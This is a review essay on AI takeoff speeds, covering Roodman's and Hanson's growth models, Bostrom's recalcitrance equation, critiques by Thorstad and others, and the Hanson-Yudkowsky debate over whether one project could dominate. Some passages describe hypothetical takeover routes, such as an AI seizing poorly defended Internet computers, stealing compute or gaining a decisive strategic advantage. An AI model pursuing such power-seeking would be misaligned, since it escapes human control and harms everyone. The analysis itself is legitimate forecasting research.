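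*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) uses its fitted model to simulate alternative histories. Starting from 10,000 BC, output on the median path becomes infinite in 1527. One of 20 sample paths reaches infinity before 3000 BC, while others have not done so by AD 5000. Starting from actual output in 2019, the median date is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. This probability accounts for random events, but not for errors in the best-fitting parameters or the possibility that growth follows a different equation.

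Roodman takes the equation seriously because it follows from ordinary growth theory with one change. The standard models assume that technology grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model, which keeps their growth steady. He lets people invest output in technology as well as in everything else.

Suppose an economy has one unit each of workers, equipment, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. A generation of investment adds one unit to each input. Doubling workers, equipment and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. With four times as much to invest, the next generation adds four units to each input, bringing each to 6 and output to 36. Output therefore grows 4-fold in the first generation and 9-fold in the second. Roodman finds that such an economy remains unstable even if ideas become harder to find at the rate estimated by Bloom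 and colleagues.

He doesn't expect infinite output. Inventions take time to spread, and when he added natural resources that the economy uses up, one simulated explosion became a collapse. He reads the result as a sign that growth is unstable in both directions, and considers AI the most plausible cause of another explosion.

The model fits the industrial revolution and the period since the 1960s poorly. When Roodman fitted it only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulated paths. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile when he refitted the model to the data before each date. Since 1990, growth has been persistently slower and steadier than the model predicts. Such runs of high and low outcomes would be unlikely if the shocks were independent, as he assumes. Roodman acknowledges both failures and thinks the slowdown might be permanent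 or a pause of about a century.

Roodman's median forecast of 2047 barely accounts for the slowdown. In his equation, expected growth depends on the size of the economy, not on its recent growth rate. The model treats decades of slow growth as bad luck that lowers the starting level, and it predicts that faster growth will resume at once. The smooth curve that reaches infinity in 2047 implies growth of about 9% in 2026, three times the International Monetary Fund's forecast. If slow growth has a lasting cause, such as smaller families, the predicted date will keep getting later. The best-fitting hyperbola in Hanson's paper reached infinity in 2004, 43 years before Roodman's date.

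### Steps or a slope

Roodman also objects to Hanson's equations. In a sum of exponentials, every mode exists from the beginning, and the later ones take longer to become visible. The industrial mode, with its 15-year doubling time, would have doubled almost 800 times between 10,000 BC and 1903, so at the start it would have been far smaller than the output of one person. Hanson's idea of a threshold avoids this problem, but it isn't part of the formula he fitted.

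The clearest test would be the growth rate within the farming era. Hanson's modes imply that it stayed roughly constant, while Roodman's B of 0.55 implies that it rose about 18-fold over the era's seven or eight doublings. The population figures are too uncertain to show even a difference this large. If population rose from 200 million in AD 1 to 450 million in 1500, its doubling time was about 1,280 years. If it started at 300 million instead, the doubling time was twice as long. In a reply to Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that an error of this size would remove the evidence for acceleration in that period.

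Garfinkel concludes that there is almost no evidence for a long hyperbolic trend before the industrial revolution, and that a single change of pace fits the evidence at least as well. Christiano still favours continuous acceleration because it is simpler. Roodman's model has four parameters, while Hanson's versions have eight, and extra parameters make it easier to fit any series. Christiano adds that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, the only period with fairly reliable data, and that three separate exponentials fit those centuries badly. Hanson's blend of exponentials can fit them, but only with a transition so gradual that it looks like continuous acceleration.

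Better regional evidence could help. Archaeologists estimate past populations from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains at a site. The case for modes would be much stronger if many regions showed slow growth, a surge soon after intensive farming began, and then steady growth again. Researchers would need to date the start of intensive farming from independent evidence, because otherwise they could place it wherever the surge happened to be. Christiano also doubts that the number of remains tracks population reliably when people are changing how they live.

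The last half-century fits Hanson's separate growth modes better than it fits continuous acceleration. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth in this period fell far behind the long-term trend. Output has grown at a fairly steady rate, as it should within a mode, although more slowly than either of Hanson's versions predicted. A third possibility is that growth is not exponential even within a mode. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour and capital, rises by roughly equal amounts rather than equal percentages, so its growth rate falls over time. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) describes the more distant past as a series of straight lines with occasional breaks, which would keep Hanson's sudden changes but replace the exponential growth between them with linear growth.

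The disagreement matters less for the future than it first appears because, as *A note on historical economic growth* points out, both readings allow an enormous acceleration this century. If modes kept arriving, each growing a hundred or more times faster than the last and lasting for a similar number of doublings, they would shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into a finite time. Hanson expects physical limits to stop the series long before that.

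The two readings differ about the warning signs. On Roodman's curve, growth in total output should already be rising, so decades of growth at around 3% count against the curve. In Hanson's account, total growth can stay steady until a fast-growing sector becomes large. In Christiano's example, an automated sector that doubles every one to two years adds about five percentage points to annual growth when it reaches a tenth of the economy. At a thousandth of the economy, the same sector would add only about 0.05 points, too little to notice in the world total. The evidence for a new mode would therefore come from the sector's own growth rate, which would have to hold up as its share of the economy rises.

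## Bostrom's theory of a rapid takeoff

Bostrom expects a takeoff faster than any change in economic history. The farming and industrial revolutions took decades at the very least, and he concedes in the fourth chapter of *Superintelligence* that a takeoff lasting hours or months has no precedent "outside myth and religion". He bases his argument on what might happen to a research project once the AI it has built can do the research.

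In that chapter, a takeoff begins when a machine roughly matches an ordinary adult with present-day tools and information. It ends when the machine is vastly more capable than humanity combined, a level he calls strong superintelligence. This is a higher standard than his general definition of superintelligence, so a machine could surpass every individual person before its takeoff ended. He distinguishes three types of takeoff by how long they last.

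| Takeoff | Duration | What people could do in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Try out responses, train experts, negotiate treaties |
| Moderate | Months or years | Use the institutions and systems they already have |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | At most, carry out plans made in advance |

Bostrom considers a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, though he doesn't rule out a slow one. The two types he favours range from minutes to years, so a three-year takeoff would fit his forecast as well as a three-hour one. Some critics dispute only the short end of that range. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it absurd to think that AI research could go from below human level to far above it in days, because researchers need time to run experiments and to make many subsystems work together.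 This is a good reason to doubt a fast takeoff, but it hardly counts against a moderate one.

### Effort divided by resistance

The theory consists of one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, weighted by skill. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort each further unit of intelligence takes. If 100 equally skilled researchers raise a system's intelligence by 2 units a year, its recalcitrance is 50 researcher-years per unit. If the project then hired 300 more researchers and recalcitrance fell to 10, intelligence would rise by 40 units a year. Bostrom expects optimization power to rise at around human level, and recalcitrance probably to fall.

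Bostrom doesn't expect a rapid takeoff from every route to higher intelligence. Better diets help most where people are malnourished, and genetic selection has to wait for children to grow up. Machine intelligence might rise faster by drawing on resources that nobody has yet used. If software is the last part to be developed, the world may already have enough computers to run the finished program very fast or in vast numbers of copies. Bostrom calls this a hardware overhang. A program that first ran on a personal computer could get thousands of times as much computing power for about a million dollars, and custom chips might multiply that by another 10 to 100.

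Unread content could also make the takeoff rapid. A machine that learned to read as well as a person could go through the Internet at electronic speed and would soon know far more than anyone. AI could also leap from below human level to far above it if programmers had everything in place except one key insight, and then found it.

Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 6* (2014), notes for an online reading group on the book, questions whether the hardware and the content would still be unused by the time the system reached human level. Both would also have improved weaker versions of the system, so its developers would probably have used them long before then. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* makes the same point about hardware and adds that extra processors help little if an algorithm's steps have to run one after another.

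Grace was right about content, since developers now train language models on much of the public Internet well before the models can do everything a person can. Her objection about unused hardware is only partly right. AI companies already use enormous numbers of chips, so a leading project is unlikely to get a thousand times more for a million dollars. Bostrom gave this possibility as one reason a slow takeoff could still happen. But training a large model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, and when training ends the same chips can run a great many copies, so the first human-level AI would probably be a large workforce from the start.

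The idea of a single missing insight has less support. Grace points out that such large jumps are rare, and that one could make the same argument about any technology. Replies to the 2018 critique quote Paul Christiano, who finds that key insights nearly always appear early in a weak form, which people then improve over a long period. His best counterexample is nuclear weapons, where there is a physical gap between the energy of chemical and nuclear reactions.

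Bostrom also thinks people misjudge distances on the scale of intelligence. A village idiot and Einstein seem far apart to us but may be close together in the full range of possible minds, so a machine might pass both in quick succession. As *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* objects, a short distance need not take a short time to cross. One reader replied that any sensible measure of distance should have some connection with the time needed to cross it. That is fair, but some connection isn't enough to work out how long the crossing would take.

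### The crossover

Bostrom divides optimization power by its source:

O = O(system) + O(project) + O(world)

People do nearly all of the work at first. When a system reaches human level, investors and researchers are likely to rush to join the effort, which raises the second and third terms. The system contributes more as it improves, until it contributes more than the other two terms combined, a point Bostrom calls the crossover. After that, each gain in the system's ability produces a nearly proportional gain in the effort going into improving it, a process called recursive self-improvement.

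Grace doubts that extra money and attention would speed up research much. She compared rich countries' spending on renewable energy research, which jumped in the early 1980s, with several measures of the technology's progress and found surprisingly little connection. One technology is a small sample, though, and giving human researchers more money is not the same as adding millions of researchers.

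She also uses Google as an example to show how far most products are from a crossover. Suppose Google makes searching 10% faster, and its employees spend half a percent of their working time on searches. They save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. Feedback becomes strong only when a product does most of the work of the people who make it. An AI that writes programs and plans experiments might do that much, though a search engine never came close. How close AI laboratories have come has to be measured, and whether one project could outgrow the rest of the world is a separate dispute.

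### What the equation implies

The equation gives no forecast until someone specifies how recalcitrance changes as the system improves. Suppose that the system supplies all of the effort, in proportion to its intelligence I, and that recalcitrance varies as I^ρ. With units chosen so that both equal 1 at the start,

dI/dt = I / I^ρ = I^(1 − ρ)

This is the earlier knowledge equation, dX/dt = gX^φ, with φ = 1 − ρ. Constant recalcitrance (ρ = 0) gives exponential growth, and falling recalcitrance (ρ < 0) gives hyperbolic growth. Each doubling takes 2^ρ times as long as the one before.

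The table assumes that the system starts out improving at a rate of 100% a year.

| ρ | Recalcitrance each time intelligence doubles | First doubling | Second doubling | Thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Halves | 6 months | 3 months | 12 months |
| −0.5 | Falls by 29% | 7 months | 5 months | 23 months |
| 0 | Stays the same | 8 months | 8 months | 7 years |
| 0.5 | Rises by 41% | 10 months | 14 months | 61 years |
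| 1 | Doubles | 12 months | 2 years | 999 years |
| 2 | Quadruples | 18 months | 6 years | 500,000 years |

In every row, the first doubling takes between 6 and 18 months, while the thousandfold gain takes anywhere from one year to half a million years. The speed of the first doubling would therefore be little help in predicting what comes next, but comparing two successive doublings would help much more.

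These times also depend on the initial speed. If the system initially improved at 100% a day instead of 100% a year, a thousandfold gain would take a week with constant recalcitrance. Even with ρ = 1, where growth is only linear, the same gain would take less than three years, which is a moderate takeoff. Rising recalcitrance therefore lengthens a takeoff from a given initial speed, but doesn't by itself make it slow. Bostrom thinks growth at electronic speed could bring doubling times of seconds in some scenarios.

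Bostrom works through two cases of his own. The first has constant recalcitrance and gives exponential growth. In the second, people apply a constant effort c before the crossover, and the system's capacity doubles every 18 months, roughly in line with Moore's law and better software. If the same effort keeps producing larger gains, recalcitrance must be falling as 1/I. When the system adds its own effort,

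dI/dt = (c + I) · I

At the crossover, I equals c. If u is capacity relative to that level and t is the number of months since then, the solution is

u = 2^(t/18) / (2 − 2^(t/18))

Capacity doubles in 7.5 months and doubles again 4.7 months later. Just before month 18 it has grown a thousandfold, and at month 18 the formula gives infinity. Bostrom says growth would stop following the formula when capacity neared physical limits, if not sooner.

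This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that recalcitrance falls. If recalcitrance stayed at its crossover level and everything else remained the same, the thousandfold gain would take more than 13 years. If recalcitrance rose in proportion to intelligence, it would take about 2,100 years.

### Moore's law and the missing unit

Bostrom cites the history of computing to justify his assumption that recalcitrance falls. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that Bostrom misreads this history in two ways. First, people did not hold their effort constant. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the research needed for each doubling of chip density grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Second, the intelligence of computers did not double along with their hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few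 people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

The point about effort weakens Bostrom's argument less than Thorstad thinks, because Thorstad counts effort per doubling, whereas recalcitrance in Bostrom's equation is effort per unit. Each doubling adds twice as many transistors as the one before, and at one doubling every two years, transistor counts grew about 3 million-fold over those 43 years. If 18 times the effort added 3 million times as many transistors, the effort per added transistor fell about 165,000-fold. That corresponds to a ρ of about −0.8 instead of Bostrom's −1, and growth would still be hyperbolic.

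Thorstad's point about intelligence matters much more. He cites a 2022 study by Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing had brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. If intelligence rises by one unit each time computing doubles, researchers got the same gain every two years but had to put in more and more effort. On that assumption, recalcitrance rose 18-fold, and the equation no longer produces an explosion.

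The same history therefore supports either conclusion, depending on the unit. Benthall (2015) complains in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that Bostrom supplies no units for intelligence, optimization power or recalcitrance, and Bostrom himself calls the equation merely qualitative until someone supplies them. On the Elo scale for chess, for example, every 400 points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Chess programs have far surpassed the best human players through gains that look linear on this scale.

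Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, concluded that resolving such disputes requires a rigorous account of what intelligence is and how far it can be improved, and that AI researchers had not agreed on one. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) distinguishes an individual's intelligence from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems with the help of tools. People today can do far more than their distant ancestors with much the same brains, so a large part of human progress has been in techne. Bostrom's baseline, a person with present-day tools, already includes both intelligence and techne.

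Measuring performance on tasks avoids some of these problems. Thorstad wrote in 2024 that nobody had supplied a plausible measure of performance that showed a consistent exponential rise. METR's measure of how long a task AI systems can complete is now a candidate, although a system that can do tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as intelligent.

### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers gave an argument that works with any capacity that helps to design better systems, so it doesn't need a general measure of intelligence. Its main premise, the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this premise, if people can build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one 10% more intelligent than itself.

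If each generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than the last, a thousandfold gain takes 73 generations. At six months per generation, that is about 36 years. If each generation also designs its successor 10% faster than the last did, infinitely many generations fit into five and a half years. But if each gain in intelligence is nine tenths as large as the one before (10%, then 9%, then 8.1%), intelligence never rises above 2.7 times its starting level.

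Chalmers supported the premise with the example of Alan Turing. He thought the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was fairly small, but enough that Turing could design a computer while the average person would design nothing important. He expected a 10% gain in ability to lead to a next gain that was, if anything, larger than 10%.

Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. The argument also wrongly equates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, and the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person may have been large. The example shows that a modest advantage can sometimes have large effects, but not that the effects would stay as large for 73 generations. Even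 a slow decline is enough to stop the process early.

### Ideas, bottlenecks and data

The gap between computing and intelligence is one of Thorstad's five reasons for doubting an explosion. The others are that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, that good ideas become harder to find, that one bottleneck can delay a whole process, and that growth runs into physical limits.

He cites drug research as evidence of the decline in ideas. US regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. The decline doesn't depend on who does the research, so AI researchers would face it too. This is compatible with Bostrom's theory, because growth still accelerates if the number and skill of researchers rise fast enough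 to outweigh the decline. Which effect is larger depends on the returns to research, which economists have tried to estimate.

Thorstad illustrates bottlenecks with an algorithm in which nine tenths of the work can be sped up without limit and the last tenth can't be sped up at all. The whole algorithm can then run at most ten times faster. Building new mines, power stations and chip factories would be harder to speed up than software. Such bottlenecks are a serious objection to a takeoff in hours, but a tenfold speed-up would still compress 30 years of progress into three, turning a slow takeoff into a moderate one.

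The burden of proof depends on how much growth the claim requires. Thorstad rejects the hypothesis that machines will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people through a process that accelerates the whole way. He grants that declining returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. Such research might be enough to produce a machine that is somewhat better than the best people at everything and runs in millions of copies. His arguments are therefore stronger against Bostrom's endpoint, a machine vastly more capable than all of humanity, than against a rapid transition to a merely superhuman machine.

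Brundage quotes a related doubt from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who thinks that intelligence may hit a kind of wall because problems grow exponentially more complex. Whales and elephants have larger brains than people but are not superintelligent. If machines hit the same wall, they might be as clever as people and know far more, but not become much cleverer. Bengio offered this as a hypothesis and said that nobody knew enough to do more than guess.

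Benthall looks for limits in a single task, prediction, because almost every intelligent activity involves it. He models it with Bayes' rule:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) · P(H) / P(D)

Here P(H) is the probability of a hypothesis H before the data D arrived, and P(H|D) is its probability afterwards. P(D|H) is the probability of seeing those data if the hypothesis is true, and P(D) is their probability over all hypotheses. A system could get better at this inference by calculating more accurately or faster, starting from better prior probabilities, or obtaining better data. Its accuracy can't improve beyond perfection, and its hardware limits its speed. In Benthall's model, a system can improve its priors intelligently only by learning from data. Further improvement therefore requires more hardware or data, which a system can't get just by rewriting itself.

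His argument works well against the idea of a machine that becomes superintelligent in isolation by editing its own code. It doesn't show that present systems are near these limits. Children learn to speak from far fewer words than language models need, so better software could probably extract much more from the same data. Programs have also learned chess entirely from games against themselves, but this was possible only because the rules determine who has won. In medicine or engineering, a system would usually have to wait for experiments.

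The feedback loop could also include hardware. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes one loop in which AI improves only software, another in which it also improves chip technology, and a third that also includes the industrial base behind the chips. The wider loops get around Benthall's hardware limit, but building factories takes longer than rewriting programs.

Benthall also shows that if effort and recalcitrance both rise linearly with intelligence, growth approaches a straight line, as in the row for ρ = 1. Bostrom does discuss rising recalcitrance in the chapter, though Benthall writes that he doesn't, and says that a fast or moderate takeoff would remain possible if recalcitrance rose slightly. Benthall takes linear growth to rule out an explosion, but the takeoff's duration depends on how steep the line is. He says that his argument is not decisive.

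### What experts expect

Bostrom's own survey, published in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), gave only limited support to his theory. In 2012 and 2013, he and Müller polled participants at two conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and the most-cited researchers in the field, and received 170 replies. They asked respondents to suppose that AI could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and then to estimate how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and within 30 years.

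The median answers were 10% and 75%. Among the 29 most-cited researchers who replied, they were 5% and 50%. Most respondents therefore thought a transition of less than two years unlikely, and many expected it to take a period near the border between Bostrom's moderate and slow takeoffs. The level of intelligence they were asked about was also much lower than strong superintelligence, which would presumably take longer to reach.

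Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts later surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In 2016 the median respondent again gave a 10% chance to superintelligence within two years of human-level AI. Grace's team also asked about an argument close to Good's, that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. More than half of those asked gave the argument at least a roughly even chance of being broadly correct, and the 2022 and 2023 surveys had similar results. The 2023 survey had 2,778 participants, though each saw only some of the questions.

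The answers depend heavily on wording. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when asked about fully automating every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2116. Researchers whose answers move by 69 years with the wording are unlikely to have firm views about the interval between human-level AI and superintelligence, which they have thought about much less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of these wording effects and also of selection effects, since people optimistic about AI are more likely to work on it.

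The same review reports on a panel of experts that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. In 2025 the panel's median member expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. This forecast is about the size of AI's effects by a given date, so it is only indirect evidence about the length of a takeoff. An expert could give the same answer because they expect human-level AI to arrive late or because they expect little to change quickly once it arrives.

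Individual researchers who have studied the question closely also disagree. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes Tom Davidson's model, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. Progress in this model is continuous, but the takeoff would still be moderate in Bostrom's terms. The philosopher Toby Ord is more doubtful. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded that July, he thinks recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an explosion, but he still finds one credible.

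Bostrom's more recent working paper, "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence" (2026), discussed in Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026), is about when to build superintelligence. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best course is to develop advanced AI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, or in his phrase, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers could follow that advice only if they recognised when to pause and could still do so, which would be very difficult in a takeoff lasting minutes or hours and much easier in one lasting months or years.

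## One project or the whole economy

A project that is far ahead can follow Bostrom's advice to pause before deployment more easily than one with a close rival. He and Hanson disagree most sharply about how large a project's lead could become. Bostrom thinks a single project could outgrow the rest of the world, which would be a local takeoff. Hanson expects an economy-wide takeoff, in which many firms make improvements that spread among them. Hanson also forecasts extremely fast growth, so they disagree mainly about where it would happen.

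Hanson worked out much of his case in a late 2008 blog debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who calls a sudden local takeoff "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts.

### A company that improves its own tools

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which asks a venture capitalist for money. It has found a set of tools that help to improve one another. Its plan is to keep its main improvements secret, use them to make its own tool developers more productive, and eventually get its costs low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools often improve one another for a while, he wrote, but at most three such episodes in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

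The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools for building better tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. Few people have understood a coming technology so early or in such detail, yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubts that seeing modern software would have helped the team much, because good tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

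Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak because his tools helped people design tools but did not improve their brains. An AI that improved its own ability to design software would be improving the designer, the part of the loop that contributed most to progress.

### Why Hanson expects many winners

Suppose a project has a thousandth of the capacity of everyone else combined. To catch up, it would have to double about ten times relative to them. Doing that in four weeks would mean doubling every 2.8 days while the others stood still. If the others doubled just as often, it would still have a thousandth of their capacity, however fast both sides grew. A local takeoff therefore requires much stronger feedback inside the project than outside it, and Hanson sees no reason to expect that, since other firms can also use better software to write software.

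Hanson's doubts come partly from his view of intelligence as the ability to do many mental tasks, each of which draws on many specialised parts, or modules. Evolution gave people many good modules, and programmers have slowly built up their own. He thinks a system that innovates well across many fields would need better versions of thousands of modules, more than a single project could produce. In nine years of AI research, he never saw the choice between reasonable overall designs matter as much as getting many details right. He compares the idea of one project inventing superintelligence to someone in the year 1000 hearing that industry was coming and imagining that a blacksmith would forge it alone.

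The size of innovations matters because luck tends to average out over many small ones. If equally funded teams each make an average of N equally valuable discoveries, at random and independently, a team's total typically differs from the average by √N discoveries, or a fraction 1/√N of the average. That is 50% for four discoveries and 1% for 10,000. Teams that depend on thousands of small discoveries should therefore progress at similar rates unless one has far more money or people than the others.

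Hanson cites research that generally finds that most of the value of innovation comes from many small steps. In 2018 he proposed a way to test whether this holds for AI. In most disciplines, citations per paper follow nearly the same distribution once each count is divided by the average for its field and year. If AI advanced in unusually large jumps, its citations should be more concentrated in a few papers, and he expected that they would not be. He acknowledged that if citations depend on a paper's rank within its field rather than the absolute size of its contribution, every field would show the same pattern even if some advanced in much larger jumps.

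Small steps can also produce a sudden result when partial success is worthless. The builders of the atomic bomb made many improvements, but got no nuclear explosion until the whole device worked. Hanson accepts that brain emulations might behave this way, because an emulation that almost works isn't very useful. Most software, by contrast, is useful before it is finished, so its developers can sell it and others can learn from it.

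Hanson's list of factors in the debate distinguishes the size of an innovation from the size of the lead it gives. Leads grow when competitors have unequal resources, when winning once makes it easier to win again, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. They shrink when firms buy from one another, share standards or can see what their competitors are doing. Hanson thinks information leaks far more easily than it once did. The form of life now on Earth seems to have eliminated every trace of its rivals, whereas farming and industry spread to many groups.

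Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added several factors, two of which favour a local takeoff. One is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. The other is whether a winner can keep resources from everyone else. An AI that took over poorly defended computers on the Internet might then defend them against other AIs, whereas a company with a better lawnmower couldn't keep resources from its competitors in this way.

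### Yudkowsky's case for a local takeoff

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) later stated his view in terms of returns on reinvestment. He illustrated it with the first artificial nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, but warned that he wasn't arguing from the analogy. In a reactor, each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If each neutron leads on average to k new ones, the reaction dies out when k is below 1 and grows when k is above 1.

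In the Chicago reactor, k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. This growth relied on a small share of neutrons that emerged after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, or 1,200 times as fast. The speed of growth therefore depended on both the return and the length of each cycle.

Yudkowsky describes three possibilities for AI. If each improvement makes the next much harder to find, AI research stalls. If the returns on each improvement are just high enough to sustain growth, AI gradually speeds up the world economy, and each system contributes only a small part of the progress. He attributes roughly this view to Hanson, but says Hanson hasn't confirmed it. If returns are well above that level and the cycles of improvement are short, one system improves explosively. It would start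 by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing access to more computers, neither of which requires a new chip factory.

His main evidence that returns could be high is human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the earlier step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so intelligence apparently did not become drastically harder for evolution to improve as it rose, though he calls this comparison heavily simplified. He also argues that economic history leaves out the most important feedback loop, in which a mind uses its gains to improve itself. Farming, science and computers made people more productive, but people couldn't use those gains to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons. An AI could make equivalent improvements to itself, so its growth should be much faster than that of human economies.

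Insights inside one system would also compound. Suppose that three discoveries each make AI research 50% faster. A system with all three works about 3.4 times as fast as before, while three rivals that each keep one discovery secret work only 1.5 times as fast. But if the rivals trade their discoveries, all three reach 3.4. Compounding makes rapid growth more plausible whether one system holds all the discoveries or rivals share them, but it produces a local takeoff only if one system keeps them to itself.

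Hanson reads human evolution differently. He thinks human brains are not very different from those of other primates, but different enough for people to pass innovations on to one another. Whole populations then gained power by accumulating culture over a long time, which resembles his picture of AI more than Yudkowsky's. Rival AI companies can also copy one another, which chimpanzees couldn't do with human inventions. Human evolution is therefore better evidence that AIs as a group could overtake people than that one AI could overtake all the others.

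### When a lead becomes decisive

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as one large enough for complete world domination. A project with such an advantage could establish a singleton, a single decision-making power at the top of the world order. He argues that this is likely if a project goes through its takeoff alone. To estimate how far apart projects might be, he looks at how long countries took to match one another in technologies such as nuclear weapons and rockets. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States.

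A project with a lead of a few months would have time to finish a takeoff that lasts days before its rivals started theirs. If takeoff lasted decades, many projects would go through it together. The outcome is hardest to predict for a takeoff of months or years, which Bostrom also considers likely.

If a follower repeats the leader's path after a delay d, and capacity doubles every τ, the leader is ahead by a factor of

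2^(d/τ)

| Doubling time of capacity | Advantage from a 3-month lead | Advantage from a 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.2-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 3 months | 2-fold | 5-fold |
| 1 month | 8-fold | 128-fold |
| 1 week | about 8,000-fold | over a billion-fold |

The last two rows match the speed that Hanson forecasts for the next growth mode. In such an economy, a lead almost harmless today would be enormous if followers still needed three months to catch up. His position therefore holds only if ideas spread faster as growth speeds up. If the delay shrinks in proportion to the doubling time, a three-month lead with yearly doublings becomes a lead of less than two days with weekly doublings, and the advantage stays at 1.2-fold.

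Some kinds of catching up would probably accelerate in this way. AI researchers could study and reproduce a competitor's product much faster than people do, but negotiating a licence or building a chip factory might still take months.

Even a very large lead in research might not let one project dominate, because the project would have to turn that lead into control of computers, factories and weapons before rivals or governments reacted. A slower takeoff gives them more time, but a project that is already well ahead or backed by a powerful state could still dominate.

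### General models and accumulated content

Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind presented in 2017, as strong evidence for his side. The program learned Go by playing against itself, without using human knowledge of how to play well, and surpassed its predecessors within days. Hanson replied that one large advance should barely change an estimate of how large advances usually are, just as one large earthquake barely changes the estimate for earthquakes. Two in a row would be stronger evidence. Go, like chess, is an unusually favourable case for learning by self-play. About seven months after DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, Facebook released an open program based on the same approach, so the large advance had given DeepMind only a short lead.

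Large language models are a more important test because they do many kinds of work. During the debate Hanson praised Cyc, a project that had been entering common-sense knowledge by hand since 1984. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), he sympathised with the engineer Eric Drexler's forecast that advanced AI would consist of many specialised services, often from separate firms. He compared the fear of one all-powerful AI to Marx's prediction that giant monopolies would take over whole industries. Firms grow when tasks need close coordination, but otherwise they often do better buying services from others.

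The same post quotes the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who objected that in image recognition and language processing, systems that learned a whole task from examples had beaten systems that engineers had divided into parts. He expected specialised services to come first, but a single general system to outperform them at most tasks once someone could build it. Hanson answered that even the best learning systems had a lot of internal structure, and that systems with a wider scope would need more.

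On this point the record supports Shah and Yudkowsky. Developers now train one model by one general method, and it can translate, write programs and answer questions about law or medicine. They did not have to build thousands of modules by hand, and models trained on text acquired far more usable common sense than Cyc did. Companies add search engines, memory and other tools to their models, as Hanson would expect, but most of the ability comes from the model.

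Hanson was closer to right that broad ability requires a great deal of content. The models learned that content from the writing of millions of people instead of deriving it from a few insights. Much of that text is available to every large developer, so it gives none of them a lasting advantage. Training also takes enormous numbers of chips, so the leading developers have been large companies that sell access to their models. This fits Hanson's picture better than that of a small team with a secret program.

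A specialised system also reached one of the abilities in Yudkowsky's scenario much earlier than he described, and without a takeoff. In the scenario, which he offered only as an illustration, an AI goes through a period of explosive growth, then learns to predict the structure of proteins, orders custom ones from laboratories and uses them to build molecular factories. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction problem for single proteins in 2020, although it was not a general intelligence and did not improve itself.

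Even a general method spreads quickly if its inventors publish it. In 2017, Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. It may have been as large an advance as Yudkowsky expected, but competitors built on it immediately, and OpenAI later used it to overtake Google. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, it would have been much more dangerous if Google had kept it secret.

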